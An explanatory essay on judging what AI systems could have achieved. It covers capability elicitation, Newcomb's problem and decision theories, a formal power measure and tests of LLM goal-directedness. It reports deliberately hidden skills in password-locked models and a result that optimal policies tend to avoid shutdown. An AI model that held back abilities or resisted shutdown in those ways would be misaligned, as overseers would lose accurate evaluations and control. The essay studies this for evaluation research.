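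A failure to bring out an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the method usually succeeds on models that have it. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that a model has an ability, and they use a method that never produces the ability in a model that lacks it. If the method works on 90% of the models that have the ability, a failure lowers the chance that this model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the method works on only 30% of them, a failure lowers the chance only to about 41%.

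Experiments with password-locked models can help to estimate these rates, and they show how much the rates vary. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples to train on, they rewarded a model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, where the model sometimes solved problems without the password. It worked much less well in maths when the model was imitating a very weak one, because it so rarely reached a correct answer that there was almost nothing to reward. Training on examples from a mediocre model also left the locked models well short of their performance with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Human testers may be in the same position if a model becomes better at some task than anyone who could write examples for it.

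A model may also be able to use knowledge that it can't state. Barnes proposes that if a model does a task that requires some skill, it must have the skill, even if nobody can get it to show the skill directly. A critic commenting on her post objects that we can't tell which skills a task requires without looking inside the model, since it may be doing the task in an unexpected way. The respondent accepts that we need some assumptions about what happens inside, and adds that the part of a model that works something out might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces its answers, much as people act on subconscious knowledge they can't report. Fine-tuning such a model to report what it knows could fail even though the knowledge was affecting what it did.

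Testers often need to know whether anyone likely to misuse the model could bring the ability out, which is a narrower question than whether the model has it. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the answer depends on whether the testers are better at elicitation than the people they stand in for, at least while the model and the setting in which people use it stay the same. A team of 100 full-time contractors may well outnumber all the lone terrorists who would try, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the team fails, the terrorists would probably fail too, even if the model has the ability. But the team is not more capable than the whole community of people who work on openly available models, and that community keeps publishing better methods. Lone terrorists can read about those methods, but the team can also use them to test the model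 again.

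## How much of its goal could the system have obtained?

Elicitation can show whether a model can do a task at all. But goals can often be achieved in part, so we may also want to know how much more of its goal a system could have obtained. Suppose the delivery robot delivers 30 parcels in one shift. It could have delivered 34 if it had made full use of its route-planning program. If it had also known in advance which aisles would be blocked, it could have delivered 40, and with faster motors, 60.

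We calculate each of these figures by listing alternatives, working out how many parcels the robot would have delivered under each, and taking the highest number, so the figures differ only because the lists do. Delivering 30 parcels looks good compared with 34 and poor compared with 60, so we have to decide which alternatives were open to the robot.

### A million dollars in a box

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, shows that people can agree on every fact about a situation and still disagree about which alternatives to list. A player faces a clear box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or both. The day before, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

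The average winnings of people who make each choice are:

*One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000*

*Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000*

Suppose she takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. If we hold the prediction fixed, she could not have had the million, because taking only the opaque box would have left her with nothing. If we let the prediction vary with her choice, she very probably could have, because the predictor would have expected her to take only the opaque box and would have put the million in it. Her $1,000 is therefore either the most she could have obtained or about a thousandth of it. As in Betting on the Past, the standard and backtracking readings of "if she had chosen differently" give different answers.

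### Did the two-boxers have a chance?

Causal decision theory holds the prediction fixed. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the million is to be there, so the theory recommends taking both. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, values an act by the results we should expect on learning that someone has done it. It compares the average of $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and recommends taking one.

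Nearly all one-boxers end up rich, and they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich too if they are so clever. David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. Lewis said the predictor had "pre-rewarded" the people who would go on to choose irrationally.

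Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who always takes one box wins $1,000,000 in nearly every round, while a green-eyed player who always takes both usually wins $1,000. The blue-eyed player is richer because of better opportunities, and would have won $1,000 more each round by taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor scans players' brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, only players with that feature get the chance to win $1,000,000.

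The two-boxer in the dialogue *Riches and Rationality* makes a similar complaint, that her opponent had more money available. She concludes that we should judge players by how much wealth they create rather than how much they end up with. If we hold the prediction fixed, a two-boxer facing an empty opaque box takes all of the $1,000 available, while a one-boxer facing a full one takes $1,000,000 of the $1,001,000 available.

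Ahmed and other evidential theorists reply that everyone can foresee that one-boxing pays better. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper, reports that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length. Evidential theorists can also explain why Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem, where a player's choice is good evidence about what the opaque box contains. In Bluecomb, a player who knows that she has green eyes learns nothing about that box from her choice, so under evidential decision theory she should take both boxes.

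Lewis called the dispute a standoff. He had tried to find a way to persuade both sides that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. But an evidential theorist cannot accept this, at least when players know the predictor's policy, because once the predictor convincingly promises a million for a choice, evidential theory counts that choice as rational. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument about riches doesn't settle the dispute.

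Wells tries to break the deadlock with a game that gives everyone the same opportunities. The toss of a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and he controls a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
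- If the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off.
- In the other two cases, he tosses a second coin to decide.

The player can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If she pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one in three chance that it contains the bill, and her average gain is about $2,667. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore pay for a box she could have had for nothing. She should also pay if the light is off, because she loses an average of $3,667 if she pays and a certain $4,000 if she doesn't. An evidential theorist can foresee that she will pay for the box if she looks at the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses an average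 of $1,000 a round. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free whether it is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000.

Both players had the same chance of getting the cheque, so this time the gap between them does reflect their choices. The game is also a good reason not to use evidential averages to measure what a player could have obtained, because paying is a sign that the cheque is in the box but doesn't put it there. Newcomb's problem may be different, because its predictor fills the box according to what he thinks the player will choose.

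### Changing what a procedure produces

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that the difference matters. They treat how a person makes decisions as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and produces a choice. A good predictor works out what that function will produce. The player and the predictor are then like two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both are working properly, it would be a mistake to suppose that one shows a different answer while the other still shows 7,336.

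Functional decision theory therefore tells the player to consider which output of her decision function would have the best results. In a causal model, let F be that output, with one arrow from F to her act and another from F to the prediction. If V is the amount she wins and E stands for an average, the three theories assess a choice *a* as follows:

- **Evidential:** *E[V | act = a]*
- **Causal:** *E[V | do(act = a)]*
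- **Functional:** *E[V | do(F = a)]*

Changing the agent's decision function, F, changes both her act and the prediction, whereas changing only the act leaves the prediction as it was. Functional decision theory therefore assigns an expected payoff of $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both, and implies that the two-boxer would probably have received the $1 million if she had chosen differently. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the causal theorist's poor results to leaving her decision function out of the model.

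Functional and evidential decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem but differ in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion that makes people love smoking also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Under evidential decision theory, in its standard form, people should not smoke, because smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. Under functional decision theory, they may smoke, because the lesion doesn't develop in response to a forecast of what they will decide. So a smoker who gets cancer could not have avoided it by giving up smoking.

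The same distinction suggests that whether a two-boxer could have had the million depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor looks for a brain feature that merely tends to go with one-boxing, she may have no more control over it than over her eye colour. If he runs an exact copy of her reasoning, the comparison with calculators is much better. Lewis wrote in *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979) that the ideal way to predict a choice is to put a replica of the person in a replica of the situation and see what it does. Nobody can yet do this with a person, but it is easy with a computer program.

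Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a serious gap in their theory. If a function produces "take both boxes" from a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so there is no possible world in which it produces "take one box" from that input. Lewis's small miracles changed the laws of nature for a moment, but here we would have to change arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This reply is more helpful to a player who doesn't yet know what her function will produce than to an investigator who already knows that she took both boxes. The theory also needs a diagram showing what depends on the function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct one from evidence may be its largest open problem.

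Functional decision theory's advice is hardest to accept when both boxes are clear. In this version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if he expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. Even if she sees the million, the theory recommends taking only that box, because a player whose decision function would have her take both would nearly always have found the second box empty. This is reasonable advice about what kind of person to be, but it is much less plausible as an account of what she could have obtained, since she can see $1,001,000 and only has to pick it up.

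We can avoid some of the dispute by saying when the system could have obtained the million. Suppose the player is a program that takes both boxes. The predictor copies it on Monday and fills the box according to what the copy does, and the program itself chooses on Tuesday. A developer who rewrites the program on Sunday to take one box will very probably get the million. If she makes the same change on Monday night, after the box is filled, it costs her $1,000, whatever is in the box. Causal decision theorists can accept both claims. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal theorist would gladly commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction.

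By Tuesday, the contents of the box are part of the program's circumstances. Our test for a specific ability holds those circumstances fixed, so it implies the program was no longer able to get the million. Functional decision theorists would say this test leaves out the copy. But a developer deciding which program to release is in the same position as the developer on Sunday, and the million is a real alternative for her on any of these theories.

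### What a position allows

Few environments react to a copy of the system's reasoning. Usually the outcome depends only on what the system does, and researchers can treat the alternatives as policies, which are rules that specify an act for every situation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use policies to measure how much a position allows a system to achieve. They define the power of a position as how well the best policy would do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

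*POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]*

Here *s* is the position, and *R* represents a goal by giving each position a reward. *V* is the total reward the best policy for that goal would collect from *s*. *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and *E* averages over the goals. Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)* because the system is already at *s* and cannot control the reward for being there. The fraction at the front converts the total into something like an average reward per step.

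Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and has to move to a bay and stay there. Its goal gives each bay a reward, which we draw at random between 0 and 1. If the robot can reach only one bay, its average reward is 1/2. With two bays, it can choose the better one, and the average is 2/3. With three, it is 3/4. The robot therefore has more power at a junction that leads to more bays, even though we haven't specified its goal.

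Turner and colleagues use this definition to prove that, in many environments, optimal policies for most goals keep options open. Shutdown usually closes off options, so these policies tend to avoid it. The proofs apply to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues caution that systems rarely learn them.

The same limitation affects estimates of what a particular system could have obtained, because the maximum covers every possible policy, including ones the system has no way of finding. The robot at the safe doesn't know the code, but "press 4, 0, 7" is one of its available policies, so its power includes whatever it could do with the contents. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a lottery. Some policy would lead you to choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win with high probability.

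They describe an environment that shows how misleading this can be. In a simplified version, the robot has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to two open rooms. The right door leads to one open room and two locked ones, whose codes are too long for the robot to ever guess. The robot has to end up in one of the rooms, and we again draw their rewards at random between 0 and 1.

| | Left door | Right door |
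|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 2/3, from two rooms | 3/4, from three rooms |
| Best policy the robot could find | 2/3, from two rooms | 1/2, from one room |

The right door gives more power, but this robot would do better on average behind the left one.

Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the system knows about. If the robot knows nothing and moves at random, it gets an average of 1/2. If it knows how to reach the three open rooms, it gets 3/4, and if it also learns both codes, it gets 5/6. This definition comes much closer to measuring what the robot itself could manage. But it takes the best known policy as given, so to apply it to a real system, we first have to find out what that policy is.

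Power also differs from some earlier measures in two ways. First, it is an average, so a position may have a lot of power without guaranteeing anything against other players. Second, what happens next in this framework depends only on the current position and the act. Whether the box is full or empty would therefore be part of the player's position, as it was for Lewis, and couldn't vary with what she was about to choose.

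### What this system could have managed

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate the best result from a language model's measured abilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as:

*Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)*

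All three results are averages. The random result comes from choosing actions at random, and the best result is what the model would achieve if it made full use of the abilities relevant to the task. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the testers misjudged its abilities.

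Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and its towers average 17 cm. Choosing blocks at random would give an average of 14 cm. We estimate from the model's skill at measuring blocks that it could have averaged 18 cm. A builder with perfect measurements would average 19 cm.

| Comparison | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best with the model's abilities | (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) | 0.75 |
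| Best with perfect measurements | (17 − 14) / (19 − 14) | 0.6 |

The model's towers were 2 cm shorter than a perfect builder's. The model lost one of those centimetres because it can't measure well enough, but it could have gained the other. The score of 0.6 counts both centimetres against the model, while the score of 0.75 counts only the one it could have gained. Under the second way of scoring, a model that measures badly can still get a perfect score for goal-directedness if it does the best it can.

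To estimate what a model could have achieved, Everitt and colleagues first test it on the smaller task of finding one block's height. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can repeat the measurement any number of times and average the results. For an 8 cm block, the typical error of the average is 0.8 cm after one measurement, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after sixteen. The researchers record how far the model's final answers are from the true heights.

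The researchers then simulate a builder that makes the same errors. Suppose three blocks are really 9, 8 and 7 cm tall. The simulation adds one of the model's recorded errors to each height, chooses the two blocks that now seem tallest and adds up their true heights. If the errors turn 8 into 7.1 and 7 into 7.4, the simulated builder chooses the wrong second block and builds a 16 cm tower instead of a 17 cm one. The researchers repeat this 10,000 times for each task and setting to find the average.

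### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks, with three, four or five simulated blocks:

- **Information gathering:** Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** Divide blocks of known height into two towers, so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. This requires thinking of different arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best.
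- **Plan and execute:** Do the same, but also build the towers step by step. Each act has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction.
- **Combined:** Plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

In March and April 2025 they tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on each task and subtask for each number of blocks. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies.

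Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. The clearest sign was that every model measured each block fewer times when it had a tower to build than when its only task was to find a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

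The scores also revealed differences between models that the task results alone would not have shown. No model was perfect at the plan-and-execute task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers to a given plan almost perfectly when that was their only task. They did no better than the other models on the full plan-and-execute task, so their scores were lower.

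The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting feature of each model. Everitt and colleagues also had the models build a 15-block tower that collapsed partway through, to see whether they would start again. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

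When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, its results improved a little but stayed well below what its measured abilities predicted. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

All these models are now well behind the best ones, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current systems. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a general trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in many areas. They left out runs that a model had not finished after about 100 steps, which happened mostly with the smaller models. As with METR's treatment of cheating, this can change a score, and a model that often fails to finish may look more goal-directed than it is.

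A low score also doesn't show that a model has no aims, because Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what it was trained to do.

### Do the abilities combine?

The estimate of 18 cm assumes that a model that can measure blocks well and build well can do both in the same task. This may be false. Both abilities might depend on the same limited resource, such as the amount of text the model can handle without losing track, just as the two booksellers were relying on the same copy.

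Everitt and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that large tasks make for long conversations and language models often get worse as conversations grow. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they did the full task by themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks.

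This is good evidence that most of the separate skills survive in a long conversation. But the researchers had divided up the work, so the model never had to decide how much effort to put into measuring while it still had towers to plan. Dividing up its own work may be a further ability that none of the subtasks tests. Everitt and colleagues agree that a poor result may reflect bad planning if the model doesn't understand how the subtasks fit together. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring before building. In the three tasks with two towers, however, the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. A model could also know the right order of steps and still be bad at deciding when to move on to the next one.

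The simulation also assumes that errors on different subtasks are independent, because it draws them separately. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of five subtasks and needs all five to complete a task. If its failures are independent, it will complete the task about 59% of the time, but if they all occur in the same runs, it will complete it 90% of the time. We can't determine from subtask scores alone which figure to use as the best the model could have done.

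A mistake about the best possible result can make the score too low or too high. If combining the skills is hard and the model could really have averaged only 17 cm, then it did as well as it could, and its score should be 1, not 0.75. But the model may have been careless in the measuring test. If it could have measured well enough to average 18.5 cm, its score should be 3/4.5, or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. This is plausible, but a model that is careless on small tasks as well as large ones would score higher than it should.

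We also have to decide what counts as an ability. If training has made a model stop after a few measurements whenever it has something else to do, we could say that it can take more measurements but doesn't, or that training has left it unable to. We faced a similar choice about whether to treat the robot's braking threshold as part of the robot or as one of the conditions it worked under.

A more specific instruction than "really go for it" would help to settle this. Testers could tell the model to measure every block ten times before picking it up, and change nothing else about the task. If its towers averaged 18 cm, the model was able to combine measuring with building and only needed to be told how much to measure. If it took the measurements and its towers still averaged 17 cm, it probably could never have averaged 18 cm.
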